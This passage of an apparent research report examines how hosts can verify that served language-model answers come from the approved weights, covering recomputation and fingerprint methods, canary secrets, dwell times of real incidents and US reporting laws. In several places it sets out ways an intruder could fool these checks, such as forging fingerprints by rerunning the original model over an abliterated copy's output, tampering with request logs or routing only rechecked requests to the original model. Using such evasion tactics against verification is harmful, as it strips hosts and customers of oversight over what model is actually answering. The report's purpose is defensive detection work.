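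On harmless requests, the copy probably chooses the expected token most of the time, so the host would have to combine many answers to see a difference, as with the quantized copies.

### Compressed activations as evidence

Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares the model's hidden states. Each hidden state *a* contains thousands of numbers, too many to send with every token. The host therefore reduces it to a few numbers, *f* = *Pa*, using a random matrix *P* that it shares with the verifier. The verifier computes its own *f̂* from the approved weights and measures the distance ‖*f* − *f̂*‖.

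This gives evidence even when both sides choose the same token. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, two tokens were enough to reach a score of 0.9997 against four-bit weights, and 16 were enough to recognise the eight-bit cache. It needs no shared sampling seed, but the host must modify its engine to produce the fingerprints.

Prime Intellect had developed a similar method almost two years before the attack on its service. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) records the positions and values of the 128 largest numbers in the final hidden state and encodes them as a polynomial, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. The verifier recomputes the hidden states and checks whether they fit the polynomial.

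Sources disagree about how sensitive TOPLOC is. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) says that it reliably detects quantized models, but Karvonen and colleagues say that its single threshold for all models misses them. The fingerprints themselves seem sensitive enough, because Karvonen and colleagues detected four-bit copies after fitting a threshold to each model. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that slight fine-tuning can be hard to detect.

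Fingerprints also prove less than Token-DiFR does. They show that someone ran the approved model over the text, but not that the model generated it. An intruder who still had the original weights could let an abliterated copy write the answer, then run the original over it to produce correct fingerprints. The extra computation would deter a host trying to save money, but perhaps not an intruder using someone else's machines. Jaghouar and colleagues partly address this by checking how probable the served tokens are under the approved model, because text from another model tends to contain too many tokens with probabilities near zero.

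### Proofs without a full rerun

All these methods require the verifier to run the whole model, but a zero-knowledge proof does not. The host proves mathematically that a particular computation gave a particular result, and anyone can check the proof without repeating the computation or seeing the weights. The proof has to refer to a commitment, a short value that fixes the approved weights in advance. Otherwise an intruder could produce a valid proof for the altered model's answer.

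These proofs are still far too slow for a chatbot. According to Karvonen and colleagues, zkLLM takes 986 seconds to prepare and 803 seconds to prove a single pass through Llama 2 13B. If every token needed its own pass, a 2,000-token answer would take about 23 days to prepare and more than 18 days to prove.

Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026), in *TensorCommitments*, offer a compromise in which the host proves only selected parts of the computation.

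1. The host runs the model and commits to the hidden states of its layers. It can't change them afterwards without breaking the commitment.
2. The verifier then chooses some layers and some numbers within them.
3. The host reveals the chosen numbers and their inputs, with proofs that they belong to the commitment.
4. The verifier recomputes those numbers from the approved weights and accepts small rounding differences.

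The host doesn't know in advance which numbers the verifier will choose. If the verifier selects an altered layer with probability *p*, a share *ρ* of the numbers in that layer is noticeably wrong, and the verifier checks *k* of them, it detects the alteration with a probability of at least

*p*[1 − (1 − *ρ*)<sup>*k*</sup>],

apart from a negligible chance of a forged proof. With *p* = 0.5, *ρ* = 0.1 and *k* = 20, that is 44% for one answer.

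Baser and colleagues compared TensorCommitments with four other methods on Llama 2 13B, which took 10.2 seconds to produce the answer itself. The table gives the results for TensorCommitments and two of the others.

| | zkLLM | TOPLOC | TensorCommitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time for the host | 803 s | 0.141 s | 0.099 s |
| Time to verify | 3.95 s | 0.081 s | 0.012 s |
| Verifier's GPU memory | None | 71 GB | None |
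| Data per token | 5.5 KB | 8 bytes | 2 bytes |
| Attacks detected | 100% | 82.59% | 96.02% |
| What a pass establishes | The committed model computed the result | The final hidden states fit the served text | The sampled steps fit the approved weights |

The detection rates come from attacks that TensorCommitments' designers chose, and the two methods performed about equally on TOPLOC's own test attacks. The paper also reports a 0% detection rate for a check on complete final hidden states, even though it describes that check as a high-accuracy benchmark, so the detection rates need independent confirmation. The comparison did not include Token-DiFR.

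TensorCommitments might suit a hospital or a small company that can't run the model itself. But its verifier accepts small errors, and abliteration typically changes each matrix by only a percent or two. Someone would have to test whether the resulting errors exceed the tolerance. The method also needs a trusted party to create its public parameters, because anyone who kept the secret numbers used to create them could forge proofs.

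### How soon the first alarm comes

The time to discovery depends mainly on how many altered answers the host rechecks. If it handles *N* requests an hour, rechecks a share *s*, and recognises a share *d* of the altered answers it rechecks, and an intruder alters a share *a* of all answers, the average time to the first alarm is

1 / (*N* × *s* × *a* × *d*) hours.

A host that serves 10,000 requests an hour and rechecks 0.1% of them rechecks ten an hour. Suppose it recognises 90% of the altered answers it rechecks. If every answer is altered, it can expect nine alarms an hour, with the first after about 7 minutes. If only 1% are altered, it can expect the first alarm after about 11 hours.

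These are averages, so some alarms take longer. The chance of no alarm within *t* hours is about *e*<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>, where *m* is the average, so the host has to allow three times the average to be 95% sure of an alarm, which is 20 minutes in the first case and 33 hours in the second. Over the 53 hours of the replacement at Prime Intellect, a host with these figures would have had a less than 1% chance of missing an intruder who altered 1% of answers.

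The 90% figure is an assumption, and for an abliterated copy it may hold only for requests the original model would have refused. If those requests make up 2% of traffic, the first alarm comes after about five and a half hours, even though the copy serves all users.

False alarms limit how sensitive the check can be. If 1% of honest answers set off the alarm, a host that rechecks ten answers an hour gets a false alarm about every ten hours. If 1% of answers are altered, true alarms are about as frequent. The host's engineers would soon learn to ignore the alarms. One remedy is to automatically recheck a few hundred more answers from the same server after each alarm. This would distinguish an isolated false alarm from a server that keeps producing bad answers.

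### Keeping the verifier out of the intruder's reach

In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) use the same scoring to detect an intruder who controls an inference server and hides stolen weights in its answers. They propose a verification server with its own isolated hardware and software. It can run slower, simpler code than the main service because customers don't wait for its results.

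The separation also has to cover the verifier's weights and the request log. An administrator of the serving cluster who could also log in to the verifier could install the altered model there, and their outputs would then match. An intruder who controlled the log could replace altered answers with genuine ones before the verifier read them. The host should also choose which requests to recheck only after the answers have gone out, since an intruder who knew the choice in advance could send just those requests to the original model.

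The host should record the customer's original message as it enters the gateway, and the verifier should apply its own approved template, so that an altered instruction shows up as a disagreement. If the host instead saves the prompt after the template and system prompt have been added, the record will include the altered instruction and the verifier will repeat it. The host should also record the answer as it leaves the gateway, so that the check covers anything that rewrites text inside the host's systems. The check would still miss changes made later by a router.

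### Hosts that store no requests

Prime Intellect promises zero data retention and logs no requests, so it had no stored sample to replay after the attack. A host with such a policy could send randomly chosen requests and their answers straight to the verifier, which would hold them in memory for a few seconds and save only the scores. This might still break the promise, depending on its wording, and it would give another machine access to customers' text. Running the verifier inside a TEE would reduce that risk.

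The host could also send its own prompts through the public endpoint and recompute the answers. This uses no customer data, but an intruder may learn to recognise the prompts, and they may not trigger the changed behaviour.

Customers who saved their answers from 8 to 10 November could also run them through the original model, because the weights of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are public. They would need the exact prompts and settings. They could check answers produced at temperature zero token by token. For other answers, where they don't know the seed, they could use cross-entropy, though Karvonen and colleagues estimate that it needs five to ten times as much text to detect changes such as quantization. A clear result could show which answers probably came from the copy and reduce the number of outputs that need review.

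### Use in production

Prime Intellect used recomputation on a large scale in two 2025 projects to check the work of outside contributors, who ran models on their own GPUs. It did the checks with TOPLOC. In the first project, described by Jaghouar and colleagues, producing TOPLOC's fingerprints slowed generation by only about 1%. Contributors did not know which outputs the company would check and faced a penalty for bad ones.

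The second produced four million samples on more than 1,250 GPUs. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports 37 false positives, or 0.000925%, and checks that typically took 25 times less compute than generating the output again. At that false-positive rate, a host that rechecked ten answers an hour would get a false alarm about once in 15 months. The announcement doesn't report how many bad outputs the checks missed.

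The company therefore had a working tool of this kind more than a year before someone replaced a model on its own service. Its advisory on the replacement doesn't mention any such check. The outside contributors were an obvious risk, but the company may have trusted its own cluster.

No host or developer is publicly known to recheck its customers' ordinary answers in this way. Moonshot AI, which develops the open-weight model Kimi K2, uses a simpler check that compares the tool calls of companies hosting the model with those of Moonshot's own service. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts reached a similarity of only 61% to 72%. An Anthropic employee co-wrote both papers on Token-DiFR, but Anthropic has not announced that it uses the method.

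Token-DiFR also faces practical obstacles. Many hosts speed up their service with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or rejects them. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way for a verifier to handle this, which would require the host to record how it chose each token, but they did not test it. Hosts also use different sampling programs, so an outside verifier would need a separate version of the check for each. The researchers recommend that hosts of open models adopt a common sampling program and let customers set the seed. For closed models, only the developer or a party it trusts with the weights can recompute the answers.

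## How long alterations and intrusions went unnoticed

In principle, rechecking answers can expose an altered model within minutes or hours. The known incidents were discovered less systematically, and some hosts learned of an intruder only because an outsider told them. The clearest evidence comes from the security company Dragos, which sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026. The prompts contained unique web links and decoy credentials, including working keys to empty accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. Dragos published its results on 19 November. *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that attackers had been stealing prompts from three hosts, in the earliest case since mid-July, and that none of them knew until Dragos told them.

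The longest dwell time was therefore up to 18 weeks, depending on when Dragos warned the host. The intrusion may have started before July, since Dragos could not detect thefts that happened before it planted its first decoys.

### How a planted secret identifies a leak

Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy credential, so any attempt to log in with one shows that someone saw the prompt containing it, as HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, explains in Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. The credential is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. If each secret contains 128 random bits, there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, and a random guess has about a 6 × 10<sup>−33</sup> chance of matching one of two million planted secrets.

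Each secret is unique, so it also identifies the request that leaked. The Hacker News reports that in the largest of the three breaches, Dragos had sent each of a couple of hundred AWS keys in only one request to one host, so a login with one of these keys pointed to a particular host and time. The attacker had stolen every request Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Some of the stolen keys came from requests that the host rejected before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it entered the host's systems. One attacker seems to have broken into two of the three hosts, because someone used secrets from both on the same rented server.

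When a request passes through several companies, the use of a planted key shows that it leaked but not which company leaked it. The tester can narrow this down by changing one part of the route at a time. If secrets sent to host A through two different routers leak, but those sent to host B through the same routers do not, host A is the likely source. Dragos could make a similar comparison for models from the Chinese developer MiniMax. Someone using an internet connection in Singapore was opening the planted links two to three days after the requests. According to BOL News' *Chinese AI firm MiniMax faces data security concerns*, this happened when requests went through MiniMax's own cloud but not when other companies ran the same models independently.

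A canary can also reveal that requests pass through a company the customer didn't know about. One canary, an AWS key, had passed through a router that quietly forwarded some requests to a marketplace, where sellers could turn on logging and read the requests they received. The router's operator later told Dragos that it had stopped forwarding requests there.

Dragos needed many canaries because thieves don't steal or try everything. Suppose an attacker copies a share *a* of a host's requests and tries a share *u* of the keys found in them. If the thefts are independent, *n* canaries produce at least one alarm with probability

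1 − (1 − *au*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

With *a* = 1% and *u* = 10%, a tester needs about 3,000 canaries for a 95% chance of an alarm. Thefts come in bursts, as the October windows show, so it makes more sense to spread the canaries over months. A tester who sent all 3,000 in one afternoon would miss an attacker who started the next day.

The alarm may also come late. Thieves tested some keys within hours, but one planted link surfaced only after 24 days, when somebody posted it in a chat on the Chinese workplace app Feishu. A week without an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nobody has read the prompts. A thief who reads them without using the planted secrets will never set one off.

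### Why canaries miss changed weights

Planted secrets reveal that someone has read a prompt, but not that a different model has answered it. The abliterated copy at Prime Intellect would have processed a decoy key just as the original did, without sending it anywhere. Prime Intellect found no evidence that prompts left the cluster. If none did, Dragos's canaries would not have been triggered during the 53 hours. Five prompts that the original model refuses would have exposed the copy, but not any of the prompt thefts, because those did not change the model's answers.

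Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes a study of 428 routers, 400 of them free. Seventeen of the free routers interacted with decoy AWS credentials that had passed through them. Nine routers, eight free and one paid, inserted malicious code into tool calls. One altered instructions only after 50 earlier requests, so a shorter test would have missed it. Another targeted sessions in which the customer's agent ran commands without asking for approval.

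Copied answers and altered answers can still have the same cause. In March 2026, attackers inserted malicious code into the router software LiteLLM, and the code had access to every request and response that affected systems handled. An intruder with that access may be able to rewrite answers as well as copy them. A host whose canary goes off should also check its weights, templates and configuration. Nobody has reported altered answers at the three hosts in Dragos's study, but the canaries could not have detected any.

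Dragos found one seller on the marketplace that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. A customer could notice such a change from the reported token count, if the seller reports it honestly.

### Together AI, Novita and the hosts that OpenRouter removed

Two other hosts, Together AI and Novita, disclosed problems in November. ENTER.CO's Spanish-language report *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* summarises both notices. At Together AI, an AI coding agent had exposed a repository credential on GitHub, and an outsider used it to download stored samples of customers' prompts from June and July. The download could have happened after those months, so the prompts' dates don't show how long the intrusion went unnoticed.

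A configuration fault at Novita, with no intruder involved, sent some requests for MiniMax models to MiniMax's own service from 28 May to 11 November. The misrouting lasted 167 days, the longest period of any incident here. Comparing answers would probably not have revealed it, since MiniMax presumably served the same models. A link planted in a request could have, because MiniMax was opening some of the links it received. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) describes a MiniMax notice of 24 November, which said the company's security monitoring had extracted links from forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them. MiniMax has since disabled this on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. Novita's misrouting ended eight days before Dragos published, which would fit a private warning from the researchers but could also be a coincidence.

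ENTER.CO names Together AI, Phala and Novita as the hosts OpenRouter removed after the study, as does IT之家's *因提示词和密钥外泄，全球最大 AI API 聚合平台 OpenRouter 清退 3 家服务商*, a Chinese report that relays a BleepingComputer article. But Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft at AI Hosting Firms* (2026) reports that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the hosts.

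OpenRouter's announcement supports the second version. It said on 22 November that OpenRouter had removed three hosts, without naming them. Under a separate heading, it linked to security notices from Novita, Phala and Together, and added that not all affected hosts had published one. Some reporters may have assumed that these three companies were the hosts OpenRouter had removed. BleepingComputer may have had another source, so some of the names may turn out to be right, but OpenRouter had still not named the hosts by 1 December. The three notices also cannot all describe the three breaches that Dragos found, because Novita reported misrouting, not a break-in.

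The missing names matter to customers who bought directly from the removed hosts. OpenRouter says it notified all potentially affected customers, whether or not the host had published anything, but it can reach only its own customers. Direct customers depend on the host to tell them, and three of the hosts had not discovered the intrusion themselves.

OpenRouter also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, some flagged by the researchers and others included as a precaution. Each must pass a validation before it regains the status. Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, stopped forwarding requests to MiniMax and told customers who had used any of three of those models to treat any secrets they had sent as exposed.

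### Faults that nobody tried to hide

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives dates for several unintended changes that nobody concealed. The routing fault of August 2025 affected few requests at first, but follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, during the fault had at least one message misrouted.

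The other two faults began on 25 August. The misconfiguration that put foreign characters into answers lasted until 28 August for two Opus models and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. The token-picking fault lasted until 4 September for Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic rolled back the same code for Claude Opus 3 on 12 September, after users reported problems consistent with the fault. It did not say what share of requests either fault affected.

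Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because the model often recovers from an isolated mistake. The small share of affected requests would also have made the decline harder to detect. If misrouted answers scored 20 percentage points lower on a benchmark and 0.8% of answers were affected, as in the first weeks, the average score would fall by 0.16 points. On a 1,000-question benchmark where the model normally gets 80% right, chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 points. Even daily tests would not have shown the fault reliably until the share of affected requests rose at the end of August.

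The three faults also overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not at first connect them with that day's load-balancing change. It later decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems.

Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Code describes a fault that began on 26 March. The software was supposed to discard a session's old reasoning once, after an hour of inactivity. Instead it kept doing so at every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed it on 10 April, 15 days after release.

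Anthropic had complete access to its own code and a strong commercial reason to find these faults. Someone who deliberately altered 1% of a host's answers and tried to keep the symptoms mild could probably have gone unnoticed for at least as long as the faults did.

### Intrusions in other industries

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, publishes the best-known figures on dwell time, which is how long an intrusion goes undetected. The median dwell time for intrusions it investigated in 2025 was 14 days, up from 11 the year before, according to *M-Trends 2026*. About 48% of victims first learned of the intrusion from someone outside the organisation, down from 57%.

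The median time to discovery in 2024 also varied with who reported the intrusion. It was 10 days when the victim found the intrusion, 26 days when an outside party such as the police or a security company reported it, and 5 days when the attacker did, usually in a ransom note. Someone who secretly replaces a model has no reason to send such a note. For a host with weak monitoring, 26 days is perhaps the better comparison, although Mandiant's cases cover intrusions in general across all industries, not altered models specifically.

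### The incidents compared

The table gives the five moments for each incident. Times are in UTC, except xAI's, which are in Pacific time (PT). "Not disclosed" means the company's account gives no date, and "not reported" means press summaries of the company's notice give no date. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) also reports that NEAR AI had contacted the affected users individually.

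| Incident | Start | Discovery | Containment | Notice to customers | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, instruction about Musk and Trump | Not disclosed | February 2025, by users | February 2025 | Not disclosed | February 2025 |
| xAI, South Africa replies | 14 May 2025, 3:15 a.m. PT | Not disclosed | 14 May, within hours | Not disclosed | 15 May |
| xAI, antisemitic replies | 7 July 2025, 11 p.m. PT | 8 July, morning | 8 July, 3:13 p.m. PT | Not disclosed | 12 July |
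| Anthropic, misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | Late August at the earliest | 4 to 18 September | Not disclosed | 17 September |
| Anthropic, foreign characters | 25 August 2025 | Not disclosed | 2 September | Not disclosed | 17 September |
| Anthropic, token picking | 25 August 2025 | Not disclosed | 4 to 12 September | Not disclosed | 17 September |
| Anthropic, discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | Not disclosed | 10 April | Not disclosed | 23 April |
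| Anthropic, short replies | 16 April 2026 | Not disclosed | 20 April | Not disclosed | 23 April |
| Novita, misrouted requests | 28 May 2026 | Not reported | 11 November | Not reported | By 23 November |
| Phala, customers' machines | 31 May 2026, 22:26 | 1 June, 14:47 to 15:31 | 1 June, 15:53 | Not disclosed | 1 June, 18:50 |
| Together AI, stolen prompt samples | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | By 23 November 2026 |
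| Hugging Face, intrusion | 11 July 2026 | About 13 July | 13 July | Not disclosed | 16 July |
| Three unnamed hosts, stolen prompts | Mid-July 2026 in the earliest case | When Dragos told them, date not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 19 November, by Dragos |
| Phala, DeepSeek server | 21 October 2026 | Not reported | Between 22 October and 8 November | Not reported | By 23 November |
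| NEAR AI, intrusion | 6 or 8 November 2026 | Not disclosed | By 9 November | By 10 November | 9 November |
| Prime Intellect, replaced model | 8 November 2026, 01:24 | Not disclosed | 10 November, 06:35 | By 19 November | 19 November |

Companies' accounts of incidents leave out the time of discovery more often than any other time. Only Phala's account of the attack in May and June gives it to within an hour. For most of the other incidents, the time from start to containment is an upper limit on how long the problem went unnoticed, provided that it ended because someone had found it. That isn't certain for the incident at Prime Intellect.

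The gap between containment and public disclosure is easier to measure. It was about three hours for the machines of Phala's customers, three days at Hugging Face, four days for xAI's July update and nine days at Prime Intellect. Novita disclosed its fault, which had lasted more than five months, at most 12 days after containing it.

The limits range from 16 hours for Grok's antisemitic replies to 167 days for Novita. This fits the common-sense expectation that people find a change sooner when it shows in the answers. Grok posted publicly, while Novita's customers probably got the answers they expected. But the companies also differ in size, monitoring and candour, and 16 rows are too few to separate these influences. The rows aren't all independent either. Phala's October intrusion may be one of the three breaches that Dragos found, and the three Anthropic faults of 2025 share one investigation.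 A median for the whole table would mean very little because it would mix sabotage, theft and software bugs.

The deliberate alterations with known dates (xAI in May 2025, Phala in May and June 2026, and Prime Intellect) all ended within about two days. Each change was fairly easy to notice, whether through bizarre public replies, restarted machines or a model that stopped refusing, so these cases do not show that hosts generally catch such changes quickly. Nobody has reported an intruder editing a host's weights to change a model's behaviour on a single subject, and such an edit could run for months without a complaint.

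Long-lived alterations would be underrepresented among known incidents even if investigators eventually found every one. Suppose intruders alter models at a steady rate for a year, and half of the alterations are found after one day and half after ten months. At the end of the year, investigators know about almost all of the quick cases but only a sixth of the slow ones, those that started in the first two months. Slow cases then make up about one in seven known incidents, although they are half of all incidents, and the median dwell time appears to be one day. Alterations that nobody ever finds are not counted at all.

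A host could better estimate detection times for its own service by running drills. A few authorised people would secretly replace a model on a test deployment, or edit a small number of its weights, and measure how long the monitoring staff took to notice. Unlike a list of past incidents, the results would include the alterations the staff missed.

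## Reporting duties in the United States

Prime Intellect published its advisory nine days after the replacement ended, although no US law on AI incidents required it to do so. California and New York have each passed such a law, but both apply to the developers of very large models, not to the companies that host them, and cover an alteration of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a host finds its weights replaced but knows of no injury or data loss, any duty to report would therefore come from older rules on securities, personal data and consumer deception, or from its contracts.

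### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law, included in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places the reporting duty on frontier developers. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A company that only runs other developers' models is not a frontier developer.

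Frontier developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to, modification of, or exfiltration (copying out) of a frontier model's weights that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

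A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of the listed ways, such as giving expert help with a weapon or evading control.

The developer must report the incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The report must include the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, but the office only has to review developers' reports.

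Customers don't see the reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to legislators, the governor or the federal government. From January 2027, the office will produce an anonymised yearly summary that combines information from the reports.

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that fails to report faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the Attorney General can pursue. A frontier developer with lower revenue has the same duty to report, but the law sets no penalty for ignoring it.

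### The condition of death or injury

The clause on weights mentions modification as well as theft, but its condition of death or bodily injury excludes nearly all tampering. That condition most naturally applies to access, modification and exfiltration alike, because the sentence lists all three together before it mentions the weights.

The condition also delays the deadline. Suppose a developer finds altered weights on 1 March. On 10 April it learns that a user with chest pain died after the altered model told them to stay at home, the kind of answer Eclypsium produced in its demonstration. The 15 days start on 10 April, because that is when the developer discovered a critical safety incident. Read literally, the 24-hour rule doesn't require an earlier report, because it applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk, and altered weights are not such an incident until they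 have injured someone.

Property damage alone is not enough either. If altered weights led a coding agent to destroy $900 million worth of data without hurting anyone, the weights clause would not apply, and the loss would probably be too small to count as a catastrophic risk.

The same act has a wider definition in its chapter on whistleblowers, where the weights clause covers any general-purpose model, whatever its size, and includes damage to or loss of property. That definition only helps to determine which of a frontier developer's employees the chapter protects, so it doesn't add to what the developer must report.

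The clause also covers only weights, so it excludes a change to a system prompt, tokenizer or chat template, even if the change leads to a death. If an intruder leaves the original files alone and runs a different model beside them, as may have happened at Prime Intellect, a developer could argue that nobody modified any weights. A court might well reject that argument, since customers would still get another model's answers.

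SB 53 indirectly addresses tampering that injures nobody. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification by insiders or outsiders, and they face the same penalty of up to $1 million if they don't follow it. A company that promised daily integrity checks and skipped them could therefore be penalised even if nobody was hurt, but it wouldn't have to tell customers about an alteration.

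### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 after agreeing changes with the legislature, and signed those amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the act close to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier model, a frontier developer and a critical safety incident almost word for word as SB 53 does, including the condition of death or bodily injury.

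| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has facts that support a reasonable belief, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services |
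| Maximum penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Public information | Yearly summary from 2027 | Yearly summary from 2028 |

After an incident, the most important difference between the two states' laws is New York's shorter deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts with California's 15 days. New York's reporting period can also start sooner. In the example of the user with chest pain, the deadline would be 25 April in California and 13 April in New York. If a hospital had already given the developer good reason on 5 April to believe that the altered advice caused the death, New York's deadline would be 8 April.

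Hochul wrote in her December memorandum that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated third party may describe the limits of its own knowledge, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This would help the developer of an open-weight model that someone altered on a host's machines. The amended act's reporting section has no such sentence, though a developer can presumably still write that it doesn't know what happened at the host.

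The new office may also adopt further reporting requirements if it decides that they would improve safety and transparency. Without a new law, it might be able to require reports of altered weights that have hurt nobody. Such a rule would probably have to apply to developers, because the act as a whole regulates them and not hosts.

### Which models pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations

A common estimate of the computing power used in training is

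*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of weights the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model that uses 40 billion weights per token would have to train on about 420 trillion tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Many open-weight models are therefore likely to fall below the threshold, and so are some of the strongest closed ones. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than this.

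It doesn't automatically follow that those models are outside the two laws. Both laws count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification that the developer applies:

*C*<sub>total</sub> = *C*<sub>original</sub> + *C*<sub>later</sub>.

If the original run took 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and later training took 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>, the total is 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup>, and the model is a frontier model even though neither stage reached the threshold alone. The models Kaplan describes are not frontier models under either law if his statement covers all stages of training, but some of them may be if it covers only the original runs.

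Anthropic would still be a frontier developer in either case if it has trained, or started to train, even one model above the threshold. Kaplan's "most" suggests it has. But developers only have to report incidents that involve their frontier models. If someone altered a Claude model below the threshold and a user died as a result, neither law would require a report, though SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents with smaller models.

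A host that fine-tunes a very large open model doesn't seem to become a frontier developer, because the definition requires the company itself to have used, or to intend to use, the threshold amount of computing power. The same applies to someone who abliterates such a model, which takes hardly any computing power.

The threshold may change. California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and recommend updates, but only the legislature can adopt them.

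### Federal attempts to override the state laws

No federal action had displaced either law by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main attempts. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House published a framework for national legislation in March 2026. In July, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override some state AI laws. None of these is a statute, and the privacy group EPIC argues that neither the president nor the FTC can set aside state law on their own.

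The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House introduced in July, would cover developers that train models above the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in incident reporting and two other areas. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published an outline of a revised version but not the full text. Under the outline, state laws more protective than the bill would survive, so New York's 72-hour deadline would probably stand if the federal deadline were longer.

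The introduced version also leaves states free to regulate companies that deploy AI models, so a state could probably still require hosts to report replaced weights if the final text treats a host as a deployer. The bill's prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses in January, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, write that it is not yet clear what form Congress's work on AI will take.

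### Securities and breach laws

Suppose a host serves another company's open model and finds that an intruder has replaced the weights. The host knows of no injury or data loss. Neither state AI law applies to it, so only these rules remain.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Result for this host |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | A material cybersecurity incident | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | A duty only if the host reports to the SEC and the incident is material |
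| State breach laws | An intruder acquires personal information or, in some states, gains access to it | 30 days in California and New York | No duty unless the intruder reached such information |
| Consumer-deception law | A misleading statement or omission that matters to customers | None | No fixed duty to notify, but silence carries a risk |
| Customer contract | Whatever the parties agreed | As agreed | Depends on the wording |

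The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US securities markets. Its 2023 disclosure rule defines a cybersecurity incident broadly enough to include a threat to the integrity of a company's systems, so replaced weights qualify even if the intruder stole nothing. It is harder to judge whether the incident is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Two days of wrong answers from one endpoint among hundreds might not be material, but they could be if a large customer left as a result. The company must decide without unreasonable delay, and if it finds the incident material, it has four business days from that decision to disclose it.

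A privately held host usually files nothing with the SEC, but one of its customers might have to file, because the rule also covers systems that a company uses but doesn't own. A listed software company whose main product relied on the altered endpoint would have to consider whether the incident was material to its own investors. It could do that only if the host or router told it about the incident.

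Every state has a breach-notification law, but these laws protect personal information, not whether a service works correctly. California's applies when an unauthorised person acquires certain data, such as a name together with a social security number. New York's also applies when an unauthorised person accesses such data without acquiring it. An intruder with administrative access to a cluster may be able to read the prompts passing through it, so a host needs evidence that the intruder did not. This is why Prime Intellect's finding that nothing on the machines read or transferred request content is important. A host that holds personal information for another business generally has to notify that business, which then notifies the people affected.

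### Consumer deception and the suit against OpenAI

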